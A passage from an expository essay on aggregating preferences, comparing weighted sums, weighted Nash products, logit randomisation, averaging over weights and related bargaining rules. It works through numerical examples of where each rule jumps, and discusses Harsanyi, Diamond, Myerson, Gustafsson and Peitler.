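Some compromises still jump. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), a survey, describes a rule with a threshold Δ that gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. For two people, the score is their total utility if the gap between them is at least Δ. If the gap is smaller, the score is twice the lower utility plus Δ. If Δ is 10 and Bob gets 83 cents from each dollar sent to him, the best division gives both people a utility of about 45. If he gets only 81 cents, the best division jumps to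 giving Alice everything. The survey suggests that Δ may be easier to interpret than α.

### Smoothing the choice with chance

Another approach keeps the weighted sum and makes the choice random. Suppose each option *k* has a weighted sum Hₖ. We choose the probabilities pₖ that maximise

Σ pₖHₖ − τ Σ pₖ log pₖ

The second part is a bonus for entropy, which is zero if one option is certain and highest if all options are equally likely. The size of the bonus is set by τ. At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one option to another can't help, so Hₖ − τ log pₖ must be the same for every option. The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^(Hₖ/τ), the logit formula. Because entropy is strictly concave, only one set of probabilities is best, and it changes continuously with the weights.

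Suppose the whole $100 must go to one person. With a weight of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for the other person, the two options score 51 and 49. If τ is 2, Alice's chance of getting the money is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent, and swapping the weights lowers it to 27 per cent. If τ is 20, her chance is only 52 per cent, and it doesn't reach 73 per cent until her weight is 0.60. As τ approaches 0, her chance gets closer to jumping from 0 to 100 per cent when her weight passes 0.50.

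The probabilities change smoothly, but one person still ends up with nothing. The method also has two costs of its own.

Inferior options keep some probability. Suppose we add the option of giving Alice $98 and burning the other $2. Nobody prefers this to giving her $100, but it scores 49.98, so with τ at 2 it has a 31 per cent chance of being chosen. We could delete such options first, but an option only slightly better than a deleted one would keep a substantial probability.

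The result also depends on how we list the options. If "pay Alice by cheque" and "pay Alice by bank transfer" count as separate options, her chance of getting the money rises from 73 to 84 per cent, although nothing important has changed. The power family avoids both problems because it depends only on which utilities are feasible and never selects an option that wastes something a person with positive weight could use.

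### Averaging over many weights

An official who is unsure of the weights could also calculate the best outcome for each plausible set of weights and take the average. Suppose Alice's weight could be anything within 0.05 of the official's estimate, with all values equally likely. If the estimate is 0.51, there is a 60 per cent chance that her weight is above 0.5, so her average share is $60. If the estimate is 0.49, her average share is $40. Her share rises steadily from nothing to $100 as the estimate rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

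This works well because the frontier is straight. But in the example where Alice and Bob could have (10, 0), (6, 6) or (0, 10), averaging the extremes gives (5, 5), which is worse for both than (6, 6).

Payments can solve this problem. If Alice and Bob each value money linearly and can pay each other, they can take the option with the highest total and divide that total however they like. The frontier is then a straight line, and an average of points on it stays on it. For this setting the economist Christopher Chambers proposed multi-utilitarian rules, which average over weighted sums. Suppose the numbers in the three-option example are dollars. The calculation has four steps:

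1. Find the highest total that any option offers, which is 12.
2. Choose a weight for Alice other than 0.5, and find the highest weighted sum available without payments. At a weight of 0.8, it is 8, from Alice's best option.
3. Find the division of the 12 that has exactly this weighted sum. Here it is (9.33, 2.67), since 0.8 × 9.33 + 0.2 × 2.67 = 8.
4. Repeat this for other weights and average the results, using a chosen probability for each weight.

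At a weight of 0.2, the division is (2.67, 9.33). If we give 0.8 a probability of 60 per cent and 0.2 a probability of 40 per cent, the average division is (6.67, 5.33). Alice and Bob take the compromise, and Bob pays Alice 67 cents. If Alice's best option then improves from 10 to 10.2, she gets another 16 cents. Under the plain weighted sum, with Alice's weight at 0.59, the same improvement left Bob with nothing.

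The outcome changes smoothly because it depends only on the best scores, which change continuously even where the best option jumps. But the closer a weight is to 0.5, the more a small change in those scores affects the division in the third step, so a distribution concentrated near 0.5 can still give a steep response.

Five axioms characterise these rules. Efficiency requires the highest possible total. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities adds the same constant to that person's outcome. Additivity means that solving two unrelated problems together gives the same result as solving them separately. Continuity limits how much the outcome can change when the options change slightly. Monotonicity requires, roughly, that adding options favourable to one person doesn't hurt that person.

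Additivity and continuity are valuable together. The product lacks additivity, which is why Jenny's decisions about killing and donating depended on whether she considered them together. The plain weighted sum lacks continuity. But the result relies heavily on its setting. Payments supply a common unit, which moral theories don't have. The third step also works only for two people, because the total and the weighted sum give two equations for two unknown utilities. With three people there are three unknowns, so a single set of weights no longer determines the division.

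*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) avoids the need for a common unit by averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In the paper's example, two equally large groups choose between options *a* and *b*. In the first group 90 per cent prefer *a*, and in the second 30 per cent do. If everyone's preference is equally strong, maximising average utility selects *a* with certainty, while averaging the choices selects *a* with 60 per cent probability. Tripling the utilities of everyone in the second group makes maximising average utility select *b*, but doesn't change the result of averaging the choices.

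In the $100 example, averaging choices gives Alice and Bob the same expected utilities as the weighted product, because each would choose to take everything and each one's chance of getting it equals their weight. In the three-option example, the compromise is neither person's first choice, so averaging with equal weights gives them expected utilities of (5, 5), although both would prefer the compromise's (6, 6).

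### Choosing α, τ or the distribution

Each of these methods removes the jump but requires somebody to choose a new number or distribution. One proposal is to choose α using the bargaining arguments. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that the axioms for Nash's solution might seem to justify setting α at 1. Those axioms include scale invariance, which anyone who already has a common unit can reject.

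Moulin instead considers what the utilities represent. In one of his examples, people who share a room each like exactly one of five radio stations. If *n* people like a station, the power family gives it airtime in proportion to *n*^(1/α). Maximising the sum gives the most popular station the whole day, maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, and the equal-utilities limit gives every station a fifth of the day. Moulin favours the product when the stations differ only in musical taste. If each station carries the only news from some listeners' home town, equal time makes more sense. If the choice is which of five sinking boats to rescue, Moulin finds the sum compelling and thinks we should save the fullest boat.

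Economists who use Atkinson's measure treat α as a value judgement about inequality. Creedy recommends testing a range of values, because changing α can reverse the ranking of two distributions. In a list of eight incomes that starts with 5, 10 and 20, lowering the 5 to 4 and raising the 10 to 15 reduces measured inequality if α is below about 1.55 and increases it if α is higher.

We could also try to infer α from past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) estimated both α and the weights from simulated choices about where to send donated food, using utilities that earlier researchers had modelled for 18 stakeholders. The estimates of α varied more when they were based on comparisons between options than on numerical scores, probably because changes in α make less difference to the choices when α is above 1. Even with a precise estimate,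 we would only learn which α a policymaker had used, and someone who thinks the policymaker was unfair has no reason to adopt it.

When options can't be mixed, a small change in α can also cause a jump. Suppose the only options are (3, 0) and (1, 1), with equal weights. The first is best if α is 0.36 and the second if α is 0.38. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by offering decision-makers a short list of policies. For a public-health programme that could contact only some of its participants, the paper finds three policies such that, for any α, at least one achieves 60 per cent or more of the highest possible score. Somebody still has to choose among the three, but can do so by comparing their effects on different age and education groups instead of debating the value of α.

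The best guide to τ is the likely error in the scores. If Alice's weight could be wrong by 0.01, the gap between the two scores could be wrong by 2, so a τ of about 2 treats gaps of that size as near-ties. This value depends on the unit, so if we recorded everybody's utilities in cents instead of dollars, τ would have to be about 200.

A distribution over weights can likewise represent uncertainty about them. Chambers's axioms don't determine which distribution to use. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that, when averaging choices, weighting each type of consumer by its share of the population treats all individuals equally. For Alice and Bob, that would mean equal weights, even if there was a reason to give one of them more.

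## Whether a continuous rule can be consistent under uncertainty

Harsanyi's theorem shows that any group ranking satisfying its premises must order options by a weighted sum. Every weighted sum with positive weights jumps on some linear trade-off, so a rule that never jumps must break at least one of the premises.

### Where the premises and continuity collide

Let Alice's weight be φ and Bob's 1 − φ, and suppose again that each dollar taken from Alice's share of the $100 yields Bob *r* units of utility. The weighted sum gives Alice everything if φ is greater than (1 − φ)*r*, and gives Bob everything if it is smaller. The jump comes at

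*r* = φ/(1 − φ)

If Alice's weight is 0.6, the jump occurs at *r* = 1.5, so raising *r* from 1.49 to 1.51 moves the whole $100. Other positive weights only move the jump to a different value of *r*. Giving Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0 would remove the jump, but it would violate the Pareto principle, because a gain for Bob that left Alice no worse off would not count as an improvement.

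So no rule that satisfies the premises is continuous on all convex feasible sets, though one may be continuous on some of them. If every frontier bulges outwards, maximising the weighted sum doesn't cause jumps. Chambers's rules for people who can pay each other are another exception. Payments at a fixed rate give every frontier the same slope, so every point on a frontier has the same equal-weight sum. Averaging over weights only chooses among these tied points, and the premises allow any way of choosing.

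The other continuous rules each break a premise. The logit formula gives some probability to burning $2, and averaging over weights can produce (5, 5) when (6, 6) is available, so both violate the Pareto principle. The weighted product respects unanimous preferences but violates independence, as when it ranked one lottery above both of the outcomes in that lottery.

Converting product weights into sum weights doesn't resolve the conflict, because the converted weights change with the feasible set. Under Harsanyi's premises, a group has a single ranking of all lotteries, regardless of which are available.

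### One hat for two people

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a hat, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and nothing if cut in half. With equal weights, the options compare as follows:

| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hat to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Like any mixture, the toss can't have a higher weighted sum than both outright gifts. If Alice's weight is even slightly above Bob's, the toss is worse than giving her the hat.

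*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) used an example of this form against Harsanyi. According to Mongin and Pivato, Diamond thought society should prefer the toss because it gives the second person a "fair shake". This preference contradicts independence, which requires that if the two gifts are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with "hat to Alice" leaves them equally good. The first mixture gives Alice the hat for certain and the second is the coin toss, so these two would have to be equally good. Diamond concluded that the axioms of expected utility shouldn't apply to society's ranking.

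Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also replied that life had already been a lottery. Before anyone knew who would be Alice and who would be Bob, each had the same chance of being the person who gets the hat, so a coin toss adds nothing. But Bob already knows he has lost that lottery. The same argument would also justify giving every hat to people with green eyes, if eye colour is a matter of luck.

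Sen had a reservation about Diamond's example too. The weighted sum requires us to compare only how much each person gains, but the appeal of the toss depends on how well off each is to begin with. If Bob already owns five hats, giving this one to Alice doesn't seem unfair.

Peitler attributes at least part of the toss's appeal to considerations that the example is supposed to exclude. People may mind losing a public draw less than being passed over. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler therefore asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. The toss does seem less important then, although it still gives Bob a chance that an outright gift would not. Tie-breaking doesn't explain every case, because someone who wants Alice and Bob to draw lots when their weights are equal will probably still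 want it when the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

A preference for tossing coins can also lead to endless tossing. Mongin and Pivato mention an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather hold a draw than choose a child herself. After one child wins, she still has the present and can either give it to the winner or hold another draw. If she always ranks a draw above an outright gift, she will never hand the present over. To stop, she has to take account of the chance that the losing child has already had.

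A rule that gives up independence can still satisfy a weaker axiom about lotteries. Mongin and Pivato describe one that the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed. If two lotteries are equally good, a mixture with 75 per cent of the first and 25 per cent of the second must be as good as one with the proportions reversed. For two people with equal weights, the product satisfies this axiom. The points (8, 2) and (4, 4) both have a product of 16, and the two mixtures, (7, 2.5) and (5, 3.5), both have a product of 17.5.

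### Adjusting before or after the lottery

A rule can apply a strictly concave function *f*, such as a square root or a logarithm, at either of two stages. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives formulas for both. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that events turn out in way *s*, and *u*ᵢ(*s*) is what person *i* then gets, the scores are

Ex ante: Σᵢ *f*(Σₛ *p*(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*s*))

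Ex post: Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σᵢ *f*(*u*ᵢ(*s*))

An ex ante rule works out each person's expected utility and then applies *f*. If *f* is the logarithm, this is the equal-weight product. An ex post rule applies *f* to what people finally get and then averages over the possible results. With weights added, the two kinds of rule compare with the sum as follows:

| Rule | Independence | Ex ante Pareto | Dividing $100 | Allocating one hat |
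|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Satisfied | Satisfied | Jumps | Jumps |
| Ex ante, including the product | Violated | Satisfied | Smooth | Chances change smoothly |
| Ex post | Satisfied | Violated | Smooth | Jumps |

The last column shows that ex post rules only partly solve the problem. With square roots and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving the hat to Alice scores 0.51, giving it to Bob scores 0.49, and every lottery between the two scores something in between. Any ranking that satisfies independence places such lotteries between the two outcomes, whether or not it satisfies the Pareto principle. Removing the jump between giving the hat to Alice and giving it to Bob therefore requires giving up independence.

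An ex post rule can also reject a lottery that everyone prefers. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people face a choice between two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, one person gets a utility of 81 and the other gets 9. In the second, one gets 64 and the other gets 25. Both people prefer the first lottery because it gives each of them an expected utility of 45 instead of 44.5. But the square roots of the utilities add up to 12 in the first lottery and 13 in the second, so the ex post rule selects the second.

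Gustafsson shows that the conflict arises even when only one person is affected, so it doesn't depend on inequality between people. Suppose Alice can have a utility of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0. She prefers the gamble because its expected utility is 4.5. But the ex post score is 2 for the certain option and 1.5 for the gamble, so the rule overrides her attitude to risk even though no one else benefits.

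Ex ante rules have the opposite weakness of treating equal chances as enough, however unequal the result. Mongin and Pivato take an example from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One option gives two people 3 and 1 for certain, and the other tosses a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets nothing. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, so a rule that multiplies expected utilities favours it by 4 to 3. An ex post rule that adds the square roots of the final utilities favours the certain option by 2.73 to 2, because the toss is sure to leave somebody with nothing. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the ex post approach and want policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

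The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a compromise. For each possible result, we find the equally distributed equivalent, which is the utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. We then average these equivalents across the possible results. When everyone shares the same fate, this rule follows their preferences about risk. If Alice and Bob both had to choose between 4 and the gamble on 9, it would choose the gamble. But with square roots it still prefers the lottery over 64 and 25 to the one over 81 and 9, and it satisfies independence, so the hat still jumps.

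### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant accepts that the weighted product violates independence and defends the violation with a story about a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get an important job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the chance of California already serves Bob's interests so well.

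We can reproduce this pattern with the equal-weight product by giving Alice utilities of 3 for Atlanta and 2 for each of the other places, and Bob utilities of 2 for Atlanta, 6 for Boston and 20 for California:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17.2 | 34.4 |

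Adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses their ranking, which violates independence. The equal-weight sum ranks Boston higher in both comparisons.

The usual objection to such preferences is that someone could exploit them. The couple can choose either plan for free, and they choose the one with Atlanta. Then the job falls through. If they now compare the two cities afresh, they will prefer Boston and pay a penny to switch to the plan they could have had for free.

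Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay. They still count the possibility that they could have ended up in California, so they are content with Atlanta and carry out the original plan. This attitude is called updateless because the couple's choice still takes into account possibilities that didn't happen. Garrabrant extends it to couples who made no plan. If the job disappears before they have thought about the alternatives, they can work out what they would have agreed to and do that.

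Some commenters objected that the couple are missing a better deal, in which Bob compensates Alice for moving to Boston. Suppose he could transfer 2 units of utility to her whenever they end up there. Her expected utility would rise from 2.2 to 2.4 and his from 16.4 to 16.8, so both would prefer this to the plan with Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that if people can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. The story is about where to spend a lifetime because compensation for such a decision is hard to arrange. The case for violating independence therefore applies only to decisions where people can't compensate each other well.

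Another reply is that the couple don't violate independence at all, because "Atlanta after losing the California job" could count as a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", with its own utility. An ordinary utility function can then fit all their choices. But if outcomes can be described this freely, almost any pattern of choices is consistent with independence, including Diamond's preference for the coin toss. The redescription is more convincing if Alice and Bob themselves feel differently about the two outcomes. If they don't, it only relabels the group's concern for fairness.

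Greaves and Cotton-Barratt question how much the product's violation of independence matters in itself. Independence is a condition on rankings, whereas a bargaining rule, strictly speaking, only selects from each set of options. They formulate a version for selections and show that the product violates it too. They object to the results the product leads to rather than to this violation, because any rule that genuinely differs from the sum must break some axiom of expected utility.

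### Deciding in advance or case by case

One such result is that the product's recommendation depends on when people apply it. Suppose Alice and Bob will face one of two problems tomorrow, with equal probability. In the first, the frontier is a straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 1), so Alice can benefit much more than Bob. In the second, it runs from (1, 0) to (0, 4). With equal weights, the rules give:

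| | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, case by case | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Product, in advance | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Sum, either way | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

If they wait to see which problem arises, maximising the product gives each of them half of their best result. If they instead maximise the product of their expected utilities today, whoever can benefit more in each problem gets everything, and both expect 2 instead of 1.25. The timing makes no difference when they maximise the sum, because the plan with the highest expected sum makes the choice with the highest sum in each case.

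Other ex ante rules with a positive α also give an average of 2 when applied in advance. When they are applied case by case, the average is 1 if α is 2, 1.7 if α is 0.5 and almost exactly 2 if α is 0.1. The loss from waiting therefore almost disappears as α approaches zero, but so does the protection against large swings.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about how the timing of a decision affects people's expected utilities. In the first, a rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, if it is Pareto optimal (no one could gain without someone else losing) and deciding in advance always gives people the same expected utilities as waiting. This derives the weighted sum without Harsanyi's premises. The second theorem allows deciding in advance to help people, as long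 as it never leaves anyone expecting less than if they had waited. Together with Pareto optimality and contraction independence, this weaker condition allows only utilitarian rules and egalitarian ones, which equalise people's gains.

The weighted product is neither, so deciding early must sometimes make somebody worse off. Suppose there is an even chance that Bob will receive 4 units that he can't share, and otherwise he and Alice will have 4 units to divide. If they wait, the equal-weight product divides the 4 units equally, and their expected utilities are 1 for Alice and 3 for Bob. If they decide in advance, it gives Alice all 4 units in the second case, and each expects 2. Bob would therefore rather wait, just as he would like the couple to reconsider Boston after the California job falls through.

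Egalitarian rules satisfy Myerson's weaker condition and respond smoothly to changes in a linear trade-off, so that condition doesn't rule out continuity. But they require gains to be comparable between people, and waiting to decide can lose even more utility under them. In the table's two problems, equalising utilities would give each person 0.8 if they decide case by case and 2 if they decide in advance.

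The same difficulty arises without any uncertainty. If Alice and Bob are sure to face both problems and their utilities add up across them, maximising the product gives each of them 2.5 if they treat the problems separately and 4 if they treat them together. Jenny likewise did worse on both of her moral theories when she decided about killing and donating separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call treating decisions separately "small-world" modelling and treating them together "grand-world" modelling. Since no manageable way of grouping decisions is uniquely correct, they want a rule that gives the same answer under many groupings. The weighted sum does so as long as each theory can value the decisions separately.

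A defender of the product can reply that Alice and Bob should combine as many problems as they can, because this lets them find trades that benefit both. That is good advice, but the product's recommendation still depends on how many problems they manage to combine.

### Plans that leave everyone worse off

Gustafsson uses the problem of timing to argue against every ex ante rule with a strictly concave *f*. In a single choice, these rules never select an option if another gives everyone a higher expected utility, which seems to be an advantage over ex post rules. This guarantee doesn't extend to a series of choices.

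Suppose a coin toss determines which choice Alice and Bob will face. After heads, they choose between utilities of (4, 4) and (9, 1), and after tails between (4, 4) and (1, 9). No uncertainty remains after the toss, so ex ante and ex post rules agree at that point. Maximising the equal-weight product means choosing (4, 4) both times, since 16 is greater than 9. This gives each of them an expected utility of 4 before the toss, whereas planning to choose the unequal option both times would give each of them 5. If lotteries between the options are allowed, maximising the product gives each of them about 4.27, which is still less than 5.

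The argument works for any strictly concave *f*, because some loss to a worse-off person always outweighs a slightly larger gain to a better-off one. We can make the rejected options better for everyone in expectation by letting chance decide who gains and who loses. Even if the better plan is unavailable because the group knows it will abandon it, this doesn't defend the rule, since the group would abandon the plan only because it follows the rule.

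The group could avoid the loss by making the best plan before the toss and sticking to it, which Gustafsson calls a "resolute" approach. Garrabrant's couple do the same. But the group must then decide which moment to plan from. In the couple's case, with the numbers above and a choice between the two plans, the product is higher with Atlanta as the fallback if the chance of California is above one third, and with Boston if it is below. If Bob's chance was 80 per cent last week but only 20 per cent when he first heard of the job, planning from the two dates gives different fallback cities.

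Gustafsson considers several candidates for the privileged moment. If each person plans from their own first choice, the problem returns whenever Alice makes the decision after heads and Bob makes it after tails, since each then starts planning after the toss. Planning from the beginning of time would avoid this, but it is unclear what the expected utilities would be for the many people who might never have been born. A resolute group also has to choose (9, 1) after the coin lands heads, taking 3 units from Bob to give Alice 5, even though the two would otherwise be equally well off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits matter more to people who are worse off, which is the usual reason for using a concave *f*.

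The argument is less damaging for people who actually made an agreement before the toss, because their agreement sets the starting point. For a public body or a donor with no such agreement, any starting point looks arbitrary, and judging each case afresh can leave everyone worse off.

### A bargaining rule that fits expected utility

Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (version of 15 November 2023) examines bargaining rules that behave like expected-utility maximisers. It calls a rule rational if its selections are the most preferred options under some ranking that satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The Nash solution fails this test because it selects the coin toss for the hat and neither of the outright gifts. The other well-known solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, fails for the same reason. It gives each person the same fraction of their best feasible gain.

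Peitler turns this requirement into two axioms. The first is "no benefit of randomization", which the Nash product violates. If the best options are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both have a Nash product of 0.5, but once lotteries are available, maximising the product selects only (0.75, 0.75), where it is about 0.56. The second axiom requires a rule that selects two options to also select every lottery between them when lotteries are available. Peitler combines these with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a form of symmetry and a weaker form of contraction independence, which applies only if removing options doesn't change anyone's best feasible result. The only rule that satisfies them all is relative utilitarianism, which adds up each person's gain as a fraction of their best feasible gain.

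The symmetry axiom requires only that if Alice may receive everything in a symmetric problem, Bob may too, so outcomes can be unequal. To defend this idea of fairness, Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. That is weak evidence for dividing a windfall the same way, since many of those cases depend on which side is right.

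Under this rule, the choice can again jump between extremes. When Alice and Bob divide $100, their fractions always add up to 1, so every division ties. If we add an option that gives Bob $100 and Alice one cent, it becomes the unique best choice. If we add the mirror-image option instead, Alice gets the $100 and Bob gets the cent. With lotteries available, maximising the equal-weight product stays within a cent of $50 each in both cases.

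Such extreme outcomes also make the rule hard to put into practice. Peitler looked for a bargaining procedure whose equilibria, the situations in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, would produce exactly the outcomes that relative utilitarianism allows. For dividing the $100, one equilibrium would have to give Alice everything and another would have to give Bob everything. Suppose each of them plays the strategy from the equilibrium in which they win. Bob's strategy leaves Alice with nothing whatever she does, and hers does the same to him. This is therefore a third equilibrium, and it leaves both with nothing, an outcome the rule doesn't allow. Peitler's procedure reaches only the allowed outcomes that leave everyone with something.

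Relative utilitarianism can also give different results depending on when it is applied. In both the problem with a frontier from (4, 0) to (0, 1) and its mirror image, Alice's fraction and Bob's fraction add up to 1 at every division. If Alice and Bob apply the rule case by case, every division ties, and their average could be 2 each, 1.25 each or 0.5 each, depending on the tie-breaker. If they apply it in advance, it selects only (2, 2). Peitler's definition permits this because it allows a different ranking for each feasible set. To get 2 each either way, Alice and Bob would have to keep the same units in both problems, which means agreeing on how much a unit of her utility is worth compared with a unit of his.

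## When the weighted product jumps too

The proof that the weighted product doesn't jump relies on three conditions: people can mix the available options, everyone's weight is positive, and everyone can gain something at the same time. If any of these fails, a small change can cause a large jump under the product too.

### Three options and no lotteries

Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between options with utilities of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and can't or won't use a lottery. The weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because the better extreme always scores at least 5. The weighted product selects it over a wide range of weights:

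| Alice's weight | Product for (9, 1) | Product for (4, 4) | Product for (1, 9) | Best by product | Best by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2.21 | 4 | 4.08 | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |
| 0.38 | 2.30 | 4 | 3.91 | (4, 4) | (1, 9) |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 4 | 3.00 | (4, 4) | Extremes tie |
| 0.62 | 3.91 | 4 | 2.30 | (4, 4) | (9, 1) |
| 0.64 | 4.08 | 4 | 2.21 | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |

The choice switches when Alice's weight is about 0.37 or 0.63, where one of the extremes also has a weighted product of 4. As her weight passes 0.63, her utility jumps from 4 to 9 and Bob's drops from 4 to 1. So a rule can favour compromise and still be discontinuous. These jumps are smaller than the one under the weighted sum, where Alice's utility goes from 1 to 9 as her weight passes 0.5.

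If lotteries were allowed, maximising the weighted product would no longer produce jumps or select the compromise. For any weight ψ between 0.1 and 0.9, the best lottery gives expected utilities of (10ψ, 10(1 − ψ)).

The weighted product jumps for the same geometric reason as the weighted sum. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the utilities' logarithms, so we can plot the logarithms and turn the ruler around those points. The extremes are then at (2.20, 0) and (0, 2.20), and the compromise is at (1.39, 1.39). The compromise sticks out beyond the line between the extremes, so the ruler pivots on it over a range of weights before jumping to the next corner.

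A poorer compromise, such as (2, 2) in place of (4, 4), would lie behind that line, so the product would never select it, even though it would still be on the Pareto frontier. An equal outcome must give each person at least 3 for the product to select it at some weight, and at least 5 for the sum to do so.

### How far a frontier can bend inwards

Ruling out lotteries doesn't always make the weighted product jump. In *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, Qin, Shi and Tan (2015) call a problem log-convex if the frontier bulges outwards everywhere once we replace each person's gain with its logarithm. They show that, under mild conditions, the weighted product has a single best outcome at every positive weight if and only if the problem is log-convex. For two people, the choice therefore slides as the weight changes when the problem is log-convex, and otherwise jumps at any weight where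 two different outcomes tie.

Every convex problem that meets those conditions is log-convex, but so are some problems whose frontiers bend inwards. Suppose Alice and Bob divide $100 without lotteries, and each person's utility is the square of the fraction they receive. An even split is worth 0.25 to each of them, while having everything is worth 1. Maximising the weighted sum gives all the money to whoever has the larger weight. Maximising the weighted product still gives each person a share equal to their weight, as it did on the curved frontiers, so the outcome changes smoothly with the weights. But a coin toss for the whole $100 would be worth 0.5 to each of them, twice as much as the even split.

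Qin and colleagues show that some bargaining problems between two firms with different costs, and between employers and employees, are log-convex but not convex. They argue for taking such problems as they are, without adding lotteries, because a lottery can create a conflict once the result is known and because economists who study wage bargaining have considered lotteries impractical.

### Breaking a tie without removing the jump

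When the product has several best outcomes, a rule can either report all of them or choose one. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) point out in their survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* that this separates two requirements that Nash's symmetry axiom combines. In a symmetric problem, anonymity requires that if (9, 1) is acceptable, (1, 9) must be too, while equity requires both people to get the same utility. With options of (9, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 9) and equal weights, the product selects both extremes, which satisfies anonymity but not equity. This can't happen on a convex set, because the product has only one best outcome there.

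A rule can break ties by maximising a second product with different weights. *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) shows that every rule that satisfies Nash's axioms and always selects one outcome works by repeated maximisation of this kind, on a family of domains that allow non-convex problems. If (9, 1) and (1, 9) tie at equal weights, a second round with a weight of 0.6 for Alice selects (9, 1). But if Bob's best option improves from (1, 9) to (1, 9.01), it has the larger product in the first round, so the rule selects it and Alice's utility falls from 9 to 1.

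Peitler finds the same weakness in a version of relative utilitarianism that settles every tie in the first person's favour. If Alice is that person, she gets the whole $100. Adding the earlier option, which gives Bob $100 and Alice one cent, still reduces her share to one cent.

Another method, by the economists John Conley and Simon Wilkie, makes the outcome change gradually as the weights change, but only by passing through outcomes that waste utility. It first finds the Nash solution as if lotteries were available. It then draws a straight line from the disagreement point to that solution and stops at the last point on the line that is feasible without lotteries. Suppose that people can discard utility and that the disagreement point is (0, 0). For the original three options with equal weights, the lottery solution is (5, 5) and the line stops at (4, 4). If we extend the method to unequal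 weights and set Alice's at 0.6, the lottery solution is (6, 4) and the line stops at about (4, 2.67). Compared with equal weights, Bob loses about 1.33 units and Alice gains nothing.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, take the opposite approach and keep more options open than the product does. Their argument is that a group may have several criteria, such as efficiency and equity, with no agreed way of trading them off. One rule of this type rejects an option only if some other option has a higher weighted product at every weight in a chosen range. Applied to the three options, it gives these results:

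| Range for Alice's weight | Options that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | (4, 4) |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | (4, 4) and (9, 1) |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | (9, 1) |

A range in which both options are acceptable replaces the sudden switch. This describes the uncertainty more accurately, but Alice and Bob still have to pick one.

These rules satisfy an axiom called continuity, which is weaker than requiring each person's utility to change continuously. If a series of selected outcomes approaches a limit as the problem changes, the rule must select that limit too. The ordinary equal-weight product also satisfies this axiom, even when it jumps. Suppose the options are (9, 1) and (2, *x*), and *x* rises past 4.5. The product selects only (9, 1) just below 4.5, both options at 4.5, and only the second just above 4.5. Alice's utility falls from 9 to 2, but the axiom still holds because the product selects both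 options at the point where it switches.

### Weights and benefits that reach zero

The product can also jump on a convex set if some weights fall to zero. StrivingForLegibility gives an example in which Alice can have up to $100 for herself while a separate $100 is divided between Bob and Carol. All three value money linearly. Alice takes her full $100 whenever her weight is positive, and Bob and Carol split the other $100 in proportion to their weights.

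As Alice's weight approaches 1, Bob's and Carol's weights both approach zero, but their ratio can be anything. If the ratio stays at 1 to 1, they get $50 each throughout. If it stays at 19 to 1, Bob gets $95 throughout. No single division at the point where Alice has all the weight can match both outcomes, so no tie-breaker can make the outcome continuous there.

The proposed repair is to replace each weight ψᵢ with

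βᵢ = (1 − ε)ψᵢ + ε/*n*

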